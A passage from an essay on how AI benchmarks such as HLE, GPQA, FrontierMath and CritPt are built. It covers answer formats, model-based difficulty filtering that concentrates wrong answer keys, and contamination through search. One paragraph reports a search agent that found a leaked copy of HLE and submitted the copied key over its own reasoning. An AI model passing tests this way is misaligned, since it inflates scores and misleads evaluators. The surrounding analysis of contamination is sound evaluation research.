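### Questions that ask for the most plausible option

Some questions make sense only with their options. Phan and colleagues defend one such use of multiple choice in HLE. Research-level problems are often hard to turn into closed-ended questions, so some contributors listed several possible answers and asked for the most plausible one. The organisers told the reviewers who audited these questions to compare the options with each other rather than look for a perfect solution.

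This argument has some merit. Researchers often have to choose between imperfect explanations, as do doctors making a diagnosis. An exam that left out this skill would miss a large part of expertise.

The best of five options may still be false. For example, a question might list five explanations for an unexpected experimental result. A specialist might give them probabilities of 35%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, leaving 25% for explanations not on the list. The 35% option is the most plausible, but it is still more likely to be false than true. If the question asks what caused the result, its writer is presenting a best guess as a fact, which is hard to reconcile with HLE's rule that every question must have an objectively correct answer.

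The correct answer can also depend on which explanations the question writer happened to think of. Adding a better sixth option would change the answer key, even though the experiment is the same. Without that option, a model that came up with the better explanation could not give it. Two careful reviewers could also disagree about whether the key is wrong, because one checks whether the answer is true and the other whether it is better than the other options.

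Most of these problems go away if the question states the available evidence and asks which of the listed explanations that evidence supports best. Experts can then agree on the answer without agreeing that the explanation is true. A high score on such questions shows that a model can judge between the listed explanations, which is worth measuring but is different from knowing the answer.

### Short answers that are hard to guess

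Some questions can still be guessed without multiple-choice options. The answer to HLE's hummingbird question is a number of tendons, so someone who knows nothing about birds could try two or four. Yes-or-no questions are even easier to guess.

FrontierMath's answers are hard to guess because they are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Epoch AI calls the problems "guessproof" and puts the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics at less than 1%. A model submits its answer as a short Python function that returns the required object, often an integer or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The prompt specifies the type of object, so the model does not have to guess the format.

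The 1% limit covers lucky guesses but probably not good conjectures. FrontierMath lets models run code, so a model could compute the answer for a few small cases, spot a pattern and extend it to the large case in the question. It would get full marks without working out why the pattern holds. Asking for a number also restricts the kind of problem a writer can set. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* draws on experience of helping to select problems for competitions with numerical answers, and reports that creative ones were surprisingly difficult to come up with. It says that in the AIME, an American school competition of this kind, the main idea is usually obvious to someone with enough practice and most of the difficulty is in calculating correctly under time pressure.

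The physics benchmark CritPt goes further in fitting the format to the question. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes its 71 research-style challenges, written by more than 50 physicists. Answers in physics are especially easy to guess, because the elegant results people like to ask about are often 0, 1/2 or π. Very different systems can also share a value, so a model could give the right number after analysing the wrong system. The physicists therefore chose quantities that depend on the details of the problem.

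CritPt accepts three main types of answer:

- Numbers, often several at once, with a tolerance set by the expert who wrote the problem. If the result is exact, the default is agreement to 12 significant digits.
- Formulas, which a program compares with the expert's version after simplifying both.
- Python functions, for results that are too complicated to compare as formulas. The grader runs the function on test cases chosen by physicists and compares the outputs.

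The one challenge published with its solution is about detecting errors in a quantum computer. The task is to calculate how closely the final state matches the intended one, as a function of p, the probability that an operation goes wrong. The answer is one minus a ratio of two polynomials in p, with nine coefficients to work out, including 32768/253125, so no one is going to guess it. An easier question about the same system has the answer (1 − 12p/15)², which is short enough that a model might get it by assuming that two errors are independent.

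For the few questions that need a yes or no, the physicists ask several related ones and give credit only if all the answers are correct. Five independent yes-or-no questions reduce the chance of passing by guessing from 50% to about 3%. The questions are usually related, though, so a model with one right idea could pass more often than that.

CritPt's launch results suggest that all this worked. Zhu and colleagues gave each model five attempts at 70 challenges, and the three general-purpose chat models, including GPT-4o, each got all 350 attempts wrong. GPT-4o had scored 2.7% on HLE. When guessing would score close to zero, even a score of 2% or 3% is informative. The drawback is that each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work.

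### Matching the format to the knowledge

A question writer can usually choose between the two formats by asking two experts to answer the question without seeing any options. If their answers match, the question should have a short answer, because options would add little except the chance to eliminate wrong answers. If their answers differ, the question may be missing an assumption, and the writer should try to supply it before adding options.

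| What the question tests | Format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving a quantity | Number | Avoid values such as 0, 1 or π |
| Deriving a general relationship | Formula, or a function with test cases | Define every symbol and unit |
| Recalling a specific fact | Name, date or short phrase | List any accepted alternatives |
| Classifying something as one of a few types | Several linked questions | Give credit only if all are correct |
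| Weighing imperfect explanations | Multiple choice | Ask which option the stated evidence supports best |

Applying this rule strictly would make a broad exam narrower. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that people could answer without options, more than half of the questions disappeared, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of the rest. HLE already has few questions from the humanities and social sciences, where experts often have to weigh several interpretations, so there is a good case for keeping some multiple choice in those fields.

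Multiple-choice questions need an options-only test before release, and benchmarks should report their scores separately, corrected for guessing. Having the model write an answer before it sees the options also helps. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text ability when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Answering first works less well for reasoning models, which start reasoning again once the options appear.

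## Removing questions that current models already answer

Before a human reviewer saw an HLE question, the organisers tested it on several of the best models of late 2024. This difficulty filter costs little to run and saves reviewers much time. It also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, and it can put the models used in the filter at a disadvantage when they are later evaluated on HLE.

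### How the filter worked

When an author entered a question and its answer key, the organisers' software took four steps:

1. It sent a text question to six models: GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. A question with an image went to only four, because o1-mini and o1-preview could not read images.
2. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a final answer.
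3. GPT-4o, acting as the judge model, decided whether each final answer matched the key.
4. A short-answer question passed if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if no more than one model got it right.

GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as the other models'. The automatic matching sometimes marked a correct answer wrong, which let an easy question through. The organisers told reviewers to check that the models had really failed, and to discard any short-answer question that a model had solved.

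The looser rule for multiple choice allows for lucky guesses. If six models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right 74% of the time, which would be enough for the short-answer rule to reject the question. Allowing one model to be right lowers the rejection rate to about a third.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives this rule in its methods section, but its main text instead requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions agree for a text question with five options, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. If one of the six models is correct, the average is 17% and both versions accept the question. If two are correct, the average is 33% and both reject it. The versions disagree when one of the four models tested on a five-option image question is correct, because the average is then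 25%. They also disagree when one of six models is correct on a text question with ten options, because 17% is above the 10% expected from guessing. In both cases, the main text's version rejects a question that the methods section's version accepts. The methods section is more specific, so it probably describes what the software did.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Many attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones. Models' answers vary from run to run, so an author who kept making small changes to a question could eventually get it through by luck. Human reviewers then cut the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final exam questions.

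### Why the models still scored above zero

Four of the models used in the filter were later tested on the finished exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%, although the filter was meant to remove every short-answer question that any of them could answer.

Random variation mostly explains why a model can answer some questions that it failed during filtering. One failed attempt is weak evidence that a model cannot answer a question. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly on 10% of its attempts. The filter removes the roughly 100 questions that the model gets right the first time and keeps the other 900. On the exam, the model gets about 90 of those 900 right, so it still scores 10%.

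Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions add to this, and the organisers found higher accuracy on those than on short-answer questions. The models had also changed a little. The GPT-4o version tested at launch dates from 20 November 2024, almost three weeks after the original deadline for questions, so most question writers probably had to stump a slightly different version.

The organisers chose not to run the filter repeatedly to remove every question that a model ever got right. They say the models' true floor on the exam remains an open question.

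Small differences between scores near zero therefore mean little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro differ by half a percentage point, or about 12 questions, and each score has a margin of 0.8 points either way. One model could score higher just because its answers vary more between runs. GPT-5's score of 25.3% is far too high for this to explain. The filter also inflates measured overconfidence, because it selects questions that models got wrong.

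### How the filter concentrates wrong answer keys

A question with a wrong key usually passes the filter, because even a correct response fails to match the key.

Suppose that authors submit 1,000 questions and that 50 of them, or 5%, have wrong keys. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. They match a wrong key only 4% of the time, perhaps because they make the same mistake as the author, so 48 of the 50 flawed questions get through. The flawed share is now

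48 ÷ (190 + 48) ≈ 20%

The filter has made the flawed share four times as large without anyone writing a worse question. In general, if e is the share of submissions with wrong keys, s the share of sound questions that the models solve and m the share of wrong keys that they match, the flawed share after filtering is

e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

The result depends heavily on s. Better models remove more of the sound questions but hardly any of the flawed ones:

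| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 48 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 48 | 20% |
| 95% | 48 | 48 | 50% |
| 98% | 19 | 48 | 72% |

About 19% of attempts passed HLE's filter, close to the 24% of questions that pass in the 80% case, so that row is a reasonable rough guide to the filter's effect in 2024. Filtering a similar exam today with far stronger models could easily leave mostly questions with wrong answer keys. The calculation assumes that wrong keys are equally common on easy and hard questions. They are probably more common on hard ones, which would make their share after filtering even higher.

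The filter also tends to keep ambiguous questions. If a question has three defensible answers and the key contains only one, models will often choose one of the other two and be marked wrong.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing language tests with each of 18 models, all older and much smaller than today's. Their method trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until there was little left to remove. In two of the tests, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, five people had labelled every question. The stronger the filtering model, the less those people agreed about the questions that remained. They agreed much more about the questions that the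 filter removed in its first pass.

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Their result supports the direction of the calculation but doesn't show how many answer keys were wrong.

### Did the filter encourage trick questions?

The calculation assumes that the filter doesn't change which questions authors write. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, argues that HLE's filter did. It examined HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions and concluded that about 29% had answers that conflict with published research, a figure also reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse believes that having to make the models fail led authors to write "gotcha" questions so contrived that both authors and reviewers lost track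 of what they meant.

Its best-known example asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key is oganesson, element 118. FutureHouse raises several objections:

- Researchers have only ever made five atoms of oganesson and have not measured any of its properties.
- Theory predicts that it would be a solid, so it may not be a gas.
- Some chemists argue that it is too reactive to count as noble.
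- Published tables of the noble gases on Earth, including one from 2002, leave it out.

Radon is a defensible answer because it is the rarest noble gas found in nature, but a model that gave it would be marked wrong. Oganesson atoms also last less than a thousandth of a second, so there were none on Earth for almost all of 2002.

FutureHouse also objects that the oganesson question is trivia and nowhere near PhD level. This objection is weaker, because HLE's rules allowed trivia if it was difficult enough, and reviewers were told that a question below graduate level could be acceptable if the models failed it. The more serious problem is that the question lacks the single objectively correct answer that the rules required.

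In describing their review process, HLE's organisers warn that questions which merely stump models "are not necessarily high quality" and might test no advanced knowledge. They relied on two rounds of human review to remove such questions, and the scoring guide for the second round has a separate category for easy questions that models got wrong.

Human review is better suited to catching trick questions, which an expert can often recognise at a glance, than wrong answer keys. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, and finding a wrong key to a serious research question can take much longer. In the worked example, reviewers would have to catch 38 of the 48 wrong keys, without rejecting any sound questions, to bring the flawed share back down to 5%.

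The filter would concentrate wrong answer keys among the questions that pass even if every question writer acted in good faith, so FutureHouse's figure does not show that writers responded to the incentive in the way FutureHouse describes. Auditing a sample of rejected questions would help to separate the two explanations. If the rejected questions had far fewer errors than those that passed, but no fewer trick questions, selection by the filter would be the main cause.

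The incentive probably did some harm too, if only through the feedback authors received. Models usually solved the sound questions, so their authors had to start again. When an author had made a mistake, all the models usually failed. That looked like success and brought the author closer to co-authorship and possibly a prize, so few would have gone back to check their work.

### Bias against the models in the filter

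Removing the questions that one model answers can give very different scores to models that solved equally many of the original questions. Suppose that models A and B each solve 300 of 1,000 questions, including 150 that both solve. If the organisers remove the 300 that A solved, A scores 0% on the remaining 700, while B can still answer 150 and scores 21%. A newer version of A that also solves 300 of the original questions, 270 of which A solved, scores only 4%.

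Phang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing each model's rank on the full tests with its rank after filtering with the same base model. Nearly all dropped several places out of 18, apart from the weakest models, which were already near the bottom, and none rose. The rest of the ranking also became unstable. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but with the strongest filter none scored above 45%, and at such low scores a handful of questions could change the order.

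Phang and colleagues also looked at ANLI, which resembles HLE more closely because people wrote its questions while trying to make a model fail. In the last two rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large, which scored markedly below chance on those rounds, while the largest models in the study scored above chance. The study included only two tests of this kind, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them.

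*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, reports a more reassuring result. It selected questions with six models, tested a seventh that had played no part in the selection, and repeated this with different models left out. Left-out models of middling ability scored within 3% of the average of the six used for filtering. The two strongest scored higher by about as much as their results on the full set predicted, and the ranking of the left-out models did not change. But this filter removed only questions that all six models solved, whereas HLE removed a short-answer question if even one model solved it, which could introduce much more bias.

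Few questions seem to be hard only because of the blind spots of a single company's models. Across 30 models and 35,550 questions, *RankLLM* (2026) found 246 (0.69%) whose estimated difficulty came almost entirely from failures within one model family, and none of them was among the 1,000 hardest. HLE is well protected against such questions because models from three companies all had to fail, but it is not protected against blind spots that the three companies share.

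Comparing average scores is a poor way to detect bias from filtering. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety test in Japanese, compared 15 models from the five families used in its filter with three models from other families, to check whether filtering had favoured those five. Two of the five families scored higher than the outside models, but they were also known for strong safety training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of filtering from the effect of training.

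HLE's launch scores have the same weakness. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used to filter the questions, scored 13.4% on the text questions, while o1 scored 8.0% on the whole exam. A filter that biased the exam against o1 would produce a gap like this. However, DeepSeek R1, which was also not used in the filter, scored only 8.5% on the text questions, and o3-mini may have been better than o1 at mathematics, HLE's largest subject.

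The filter probably lowered the scores of the models used in it, and so exaggerated the progress of the first models released after them. Some of the rise from o1's 8.0% to GPT-5's 25.3% is there because o1 was used to select questions it could not answer. Phang and colleagues recommend against measuring a filtered test's difficulty with the models that filtered it, but HLE's launch results include four models used in its filter. The bias should be small in comparisons between models released in late 2026, since none of them was used in the filter and they differ greatly from their 2024 predecessors.

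### Other ways to choose hard questions

Skipping the difficulty filter would avoid both problems. In the worked example, the flawed share would stay at 5%, but the models would score about 76% at release, leaving little room to measure improvement. Reviewers would also have to read 1,000 questions to find the 190 sound ones that the models could not solve. Reviewing every question would have been impractical for HLE, which had 70,000 attempts.

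A looser filter is more practical. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, started with 2,200 machine-generated questions and kept those that no more than two of four models answered correctly. That left 1,013 for people to review:

| Models that answered correctly | Questions |
|---|---|
| None of four | 147 |
| One of four | 256 |
| Two of four | 610 |

HLE's short-answer rule would have kept only the 147 questions in the first row. *ARCH-B* treats those as suspect, because a question that every model misses may be difficult, ambiguous or invalid. The other 866 are safer because at least one model's answer matched the key, although some matches could be luck. Including them means that models score higher from the start and the test becomes outdated sooner.

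Benchmark makers can also filter groups of questions instead of single ones. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 tasks grouped into "worlds" of related tasks. Its makers considered only worlds with at least 16 approved tasks, ranked them by the average score of three recent models on the 16 hardest tasks in each, and kept the ten with the lowest averages. One broken task can lower a world's average by at most a sixteenth of the full mark, so it has much less influence than in HLE, where a wrong answer key could get a question through on its own. Broken tasks still have some advantage, because models tend to fail them and the ranking uses the hardest tasks.

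Builders who remove questions that current models answer correctly can also use the models' responses to find wrong answer keys. If several models independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may well be wrong, since an easy question with a wrong key should produce this pattern. Sending these questions to an expert first would take little extra work and catch many of the errors that the filtering lets through. The expert is still necessary because models sometimes share a misconception, and a question that exposes one is worth keeping.

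Builders can also use people to judge difficulty, as GPQA did. An expert who solves a question also checks its answer key, which a model that fails the question cannot do. But using experts costs far more, and difficulty for people does not reliably predict difficulty for models, as Ardito found with hard but widely taught mathematics. If questions were chosen only by expert ratings, the exam would therefore contain many that models already answer.

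The best compromise is probably to remove the obviously easy questions with a loose model filter and pay a second expert to solve the ones that every model missed. In the worked example, the second expert would solve 238 questions instead of 1,000. At GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour, half an hour on each would cost about $12,000.

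## Testing whether the answer can be looked up

The models in HLE's difficulty filter worked without a search engine, so some questions got through only because the answer was on a web page that the models could not open. Benchmark makers therefore want search resistance as well as difficulty, meaning that nobody can answer a question quickly by looking it up. A model can find an answer online in three ways:

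- One page states it, as thousands of pages do for the half-life of iodine-131.
- Several sources each contain part of it. Someone looking up HLE's hummingbird question might find the bone in one anatomy paper and the tendons in another, and would have to understand both.
- A copy of the test is online, with the answer key beside the question. The model can copy the key without knowing anything about the subject.

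HLE's rules forbid questions that a quick search can answer but allow "non-trivial syntheses of published information". Rules for question writers can't prevent leaked copies, which appear only after release.

The hummingbird question seems hard to answer with a quick search. In one run from OpenRouter's *HLE* (2026), which compares search engines on the exam's text questions, a model searched once and answered 3, with 45% confidence. The source it used described the surrounding anatomy but did not give the count.

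### GPQA's test with non-experts

GPQA's makers tested search resistance on people. They gave the questions to PhD candidates from other fields, who had an incentive to do well and could use the web without restriction. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which summarises the results, these non-experts spent more than 30 minutes on average and got 34% right. The experts had or were working towards a PhD in the question's own field. Correcting for guessing among four options widens the gap between the groups in relative terms:

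| Group | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25% | 0% |
| Non-experts with web access | 34% | 12% |
| Experts | 65% | 53% |
| Experts, adjusted | 74% | 65% |

GPQA's authors, quoted in From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, say the adjustment in the last row allows for the experts' own mistakes on very hard questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead describes it as leaving out questions that the experts later identified as flawed, but the authors' own description is the better guide.

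This is good evidence that most of the answers were not on an easily found page. If they had been, capable people with half an hour would have found more than about one in eight. Three non-experts answered each of the 448 questions, which gives the 34% a margin of roughly 2.5 points either way, so they did better than guessing. Searching may have helped, but so may general scientific training or ruling out weak options. The published figures include no group that worked without the web, which would have separated the effect of searching from the others.

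The test does not show that the answers are missing from the web. A biologist who doesn't know the right chemical term may not know what to search for, and may not recognise the answer on the right page, while a chemist might find it in a textbook within a minute. "Google-proof", the phrase in GPQA's name, is therefore too strong. The non-experts' failure also doesn't show that a question requires reasoning, because an obscure fact is hard to find too. From the New World makes a similar complaint about people who call GPQA a reasoning benchmark.

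The scores of 34% for non-experts and 65% for experts come from the full set of 448 GPQA questions, although Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* attributes them to GPQA Diamond. Diamond contains only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. With three non-experts per question, at most one could be right, so their score on Diamond cannot have been above 33%. The experts must have scored well above 65%.

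### HLE's check with search models

HLE's organisers used models instead of people, and ran their check after the exam's first release. Phan and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Models answered the questions with and without search. The search models were versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Perplexity's Sonar models.
2. The organisers flagged a question if a model got it right with search and wrong without.
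3. They inspected each flagged question by hand and removed it if a web search easily turned up the answer.

The third step matters because models' answers vary between runs. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without search. It would fail without search and then succeed with search on 9% of questions (0.9 × 0.1), which would be 225 false alarms in an exam of 2,500.

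The procedure can also miss searchable questions. If three models each find the right page on 30% of their attempts and get one attempt each, all three would miss it about a third of the time. The procedure misses searchable questions whose answer key is wrong too, because a correct answer found online will not match the key.

"Easily found" also has a narrow meaning in HLE. First-round reviewers had to give zero to any question that was searchable on the web, but the second-round rubric defines "found online" as found "via a simple search online" and adds that research papers, journals and books "are fine". A question could therefore stay in HLE even if a journal article states the answer outright.

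There is a reasonable case for allowing answers that are published but hard to find. Knowing the literature is a large part of expertise in many fields, and a rule against published answers would leave mostly calculations and unpublished experiments. But whether a question qualifies then depends on how good the search tools are. An article that took a person an afternoon to find in 2024 may take less than a minute in 2026 for a search agent, a model that searches repeatedly and reads the results.

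Phan and colleagues report that leading models scored about the same before and after the removals. That is reassuring for anyone comparing scores from different versions of the exam, but it is weak evidence about search resistance if the models took the exam without search, as they did for the published results. If the organisers removed 100 of 2,600 questions, all of which a model scoring 8% had got wrong, its score would rise only to 8.3%. Scores with search before and after the removals would have been much more informative, as would the number of questions flagged and removed, but Phan and colleagues report neither.

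### Why answers become easier to find

Search agents have improved a great deal since the organisers ran their check. By mid-2025, web access raised the HLE score of xAI's Grok 4 from 25.4% to 38.6% (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*). In August 2026, OpenRouter measured 77.4% for Claude Opus 5 when it could read excerpts from search results but could not open full pages or run code. The sample was only 84 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 67.4% to 85.0%.

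Most of the benefit of searching seems to come early. With the search engine Exa, Opus 5 scored 68.5% with one search, 71.4% with up to five turns and 74.2% with up to 25. With Perplexity, it scored 75.3%, 71.7% and 77.4%. The dip at five turns is probably chance, since each of these samples had fewer than 100 questions. Long searches would probably matter more if many answers had to be pieced together from different sources.

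Chen et al. (2026) point out that a search benchmark's difficulty can also shift substantially as people add, edit and delete web pages. Some of the new pages discuss the benchmark itself. HLE's website and paper print the hummingbird question, and OpenRouter repeats it, although none gives the official answer. FutureHouse, however, had to state the answer key to explain what was wrong with the oganesson question, so a model that searches for that question may now find the key in FutureHouse's criticism.

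*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a search for 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each subject. MMLU has been public since 2020. The researchers searched for the first 150 characters of each question and read the excerpts from the top five results. The correct answer appeared for 25.3% of the questions. Some of those matches must be accidental, because a short answer such as "4" can appear anywhere. When more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences also had to appear, the figure fell to 13.8%. This stricter count misses paraphrased copies, so the true figure may be higher.

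### Copies of the test in search results

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers, either in training or through search during the test. Researchers had long worried about contamination in training. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI showed that search could be a problem too. Han is also one of HLE's first authors.

Between May and June 2025, they ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. They then counted how often an agent retrieved an apparent copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models:

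| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the exam and submitted that one instead. It was about 20 points more accurate on HLE questions where it had retrieved a copy than on the rest. For Sonar Pro, the difference was more than 10 points.

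Questions with copies in the results might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies raised an agent's overall HLE score by about half a point (3.4% of 15). That is too little to change a general assessment of what models can do, but it could change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

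The 3% figure is rough. The detection program looked for web addresses that contained "huggingface" and, for HLE, the letters "hle". It would miss a copy under another name and count an unrelated dataset with "athlete" in its address. The figure also applies only to Perplexity's agents. Han and colleagues also tested agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

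To see how much of the benefit of search was legitimate, Han and colleagues limited results to pages from before each benchmark's release. Unrestricted search had roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's HLE score. With the date limit, the score was visibly lower but still well above what it was without search, so much of the improvement seems to have come from ordinary pages that already existed. How much is uncertain, because the filter relied on dates that some pages lack. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, conclude that such filters are not good enough for credible tests about the past and recommend frozen copies of the web.

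The agents scored about the same on GPQA with search, without it and with Hugging Face blocked. Apparently they could already answer most of the questions unaided, even though these questions had defeated people with web access.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues looked at what the agents read. They distinguished between a link to a site that might host a benchmark, a page with the question's text or source but no answer, and a page with both the question and the answer. They mainly tested Alibaba's agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, including 149 from HLE.

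On the HLE questions, the agent scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it. Search returned at least one suspicious link for 72 of the 149 questions, but the agent read a page with the answer for only three. It got all three right, which accounts for at most two points of the nine-point gain.

Wang and colleagues estimate that HLE scores are inflated by up to 4%. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score and its 20.8% on questions with no suspicious links. If so, it is probably too high, because a link to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face does not mean that the agent saw an answer, and questions with and without such links may differ in difficulty.

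The agent found pages containing the answers much more often on older tests. On MedMCQA, which takes its questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it read such a page for 24% of questions. Its current answer was right 19% of the time just before it read the page and 79% of the time one step later. On other medical tests, Wang and colleagues found that some leaks came from sites that a block on Hugging Face would miss, such as the homework-help service Chegg.

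Leaked answers can be common and still barely raise a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much.

Valyu, a search agent that appears to rely on curated sources, had no leaks on the same 100 questions but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA. PubMedQA takes its questions from research articles in the PubMed database, so an agent that finds the original article is doing what a good researcher would do. The high rate reflects a weakness in the test's design rather than a leaked copy of the test.

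### Keeping leaked answers out of the score

HLE's organisers, like GPQA's, require users to request access to the dataset on Hugging Face. They also include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the dataset and remove it from training data. Neither measure stops someone with access from uploading an open copy. Han and colleagues found such copies of both tests, some with the canary string removed. They asked for several HLE copies to be removed or restricted, but this only works for copies that someone has noticed.

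Testers can also block websites during the exam. Han and colleagues recommend that testers also search everything the agent retrieves for the exact question text, and have people or another model review its steps. Anthropic took similar precautions with Claude Fable 5.1 and marked retrieved answers wrong. This rule is strict, since the model might have solved some of those questions without looking them up.

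Differences in blocking make scores with tools hard to compare. OpenRouter's 77.4% for Claude Opus 5 is well above the 65.0% that Anthropic reports for the newer Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 could open full pages and run code. OpenRouter describes no blocklist. Its small samples, its own choice of judge model and the lack of image questions may explain much of the gap, but leaked answers could also have contributed. Opus 5 scored 68.6% in a larger run of 595 questions with a different search engine.

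A held-out set, such as HLE's private questions, protects better against leaked copies. These questions are separate from the 2,500 public ones, though some press reports wrongly say that most of the exam is hidden. After the launch, the organisers accepted thousands of late submissions and used them to create a second private set, which Phan and colleagues describe as similar to the original in difficulty and quality.

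Phan and colleagues do not publish a comparison of public and private scores. Ideally there would be four scores for each model, as in this invented example:

| | Public questions | Private questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 60% | 58% |
| With search | 66% | 62% |

The two-point gap without search could mean that the model memorised some public questions in training. Search adds four points on the private questions, where there should be no copies to find, and six on the public ones. The extra two points are a rough estimate of how much leaked copies raise the score.

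HLE may be too small to detect the half-point effect that Han and colleagues' results imply. If a model scores about 55% and the private set has 500 questions, the gap between its public and private scores has a margin of error of almost five points either way. Even a huge private set would leave a margin of two points, because the public set has only 2,500 questions. Comparing the scores could rule out large-scale memorisation, but not a half-point effect.

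Private questions can also leak. A tester has to send them to the company that runs the model, and a search agent may send parts of them to another company's search engine. Han and colleagues warn that publishing an agent's search logs can spread a benchmark further. A careful organiser would usually run private questions without search and retire them after a limited number of tests with search.

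Reporting scores with and without tools separately takes little effort and should be standard. The difference between them may not come from search alone, because "tools" often includes code as well, as it does in Anthropic's results.

A score without tools can also be contaminated. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. They tested eleven models on search benchmarks without search tools, and the models still did surprisingly well. Newer models had learned in training what an older model had to look up.

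### BrowseComp makes searching the skill

The task in BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, is to find the answer online. Its 1,266 questions cover subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. A typical question describes a person or thing through several clues. Each clue may fit thousands of candidates, but only one candidate fits them all, so finding the answer can take hours while checking it takes minutes.

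According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's makers also screened out easy questions by confirming that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could solve the ones they kept. HLE's check is similar but has a different aim. An HLE question is still valid if its answer comes from an unpublished experiment and is nowhere online, whereas BrowseComp could not use such a question because searching would never turn up the answer.

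Han and colleagues recommend tests like BrowseComp for judging search agents, since HLE was not designed to measure search skill. A model with search can do well on HLE because it already knew most of the answers. However, BrowseComp is just as exposed to leaked copies. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs.

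Researchers have tried two fixes. Chen et al. built BrowseComp-Plus, where every agent searches the same fixed collection of documents, and *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* introduces a version with tens of millions of Wikipedia documents. A fixed collection keeps out new copies of the test and lets other researchers repeat the result, but models can still learn its contents in training. *LiveBrowseComp* instead uses questions tied to a particular period and replaces them regularly. This makes memorisation less useful, but scores from different months are hard to compare because they come from different questions.

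## Having experts check questions for ambiguity before release

Sometimes every model fails a question, and no search turns up the answer, only because the question is badly worded. The usual safeguard is to have another expert check it before release. The expert can either read the question with its answer key and rationale and judge whether they hold up, or answer it blind, seeing only the question, and compare answers afterwards. HLE relied on reading because it is fast. GPQA and SimpleQA had people answer blind, which finds more ambiguity but costs more.

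### Why a blind solver notices more

The draft question about iodine-131 from earlier, "How much is left after two weeks?", has 119 as its key. A reviewer who reads the author's calculation sees the right formula, checks the arithmetic and approves the question, because the calculation supplies everything the question leaves out, such as the unit and whether excretion counts. Specialists who get only the question might answer 106 or 3.2 instead. Even if each of them settles on one reading without noticing the ambiguity, the mismatch with the key exposes the problem.

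One blind solver will not always expose it. Suppose that a question has two defensible readings, that 70% of experts choose one and 30% the other, and that the author is no different from the rest. The author and one solver then choose the same reading 58% of the time:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

If a question has two readings and three in ten experts, including question writers, would choose the less common one, a single solver who hasn't seen the writer's answer exposes the ambiguity 42% of the time. Two solvers expose it 63% of the time and three 75%. If only one expert in ten would choose the less common reading, a single solver exposes it 18% of the time. A careful reader who is looking for other interpretations may do better on such questions.

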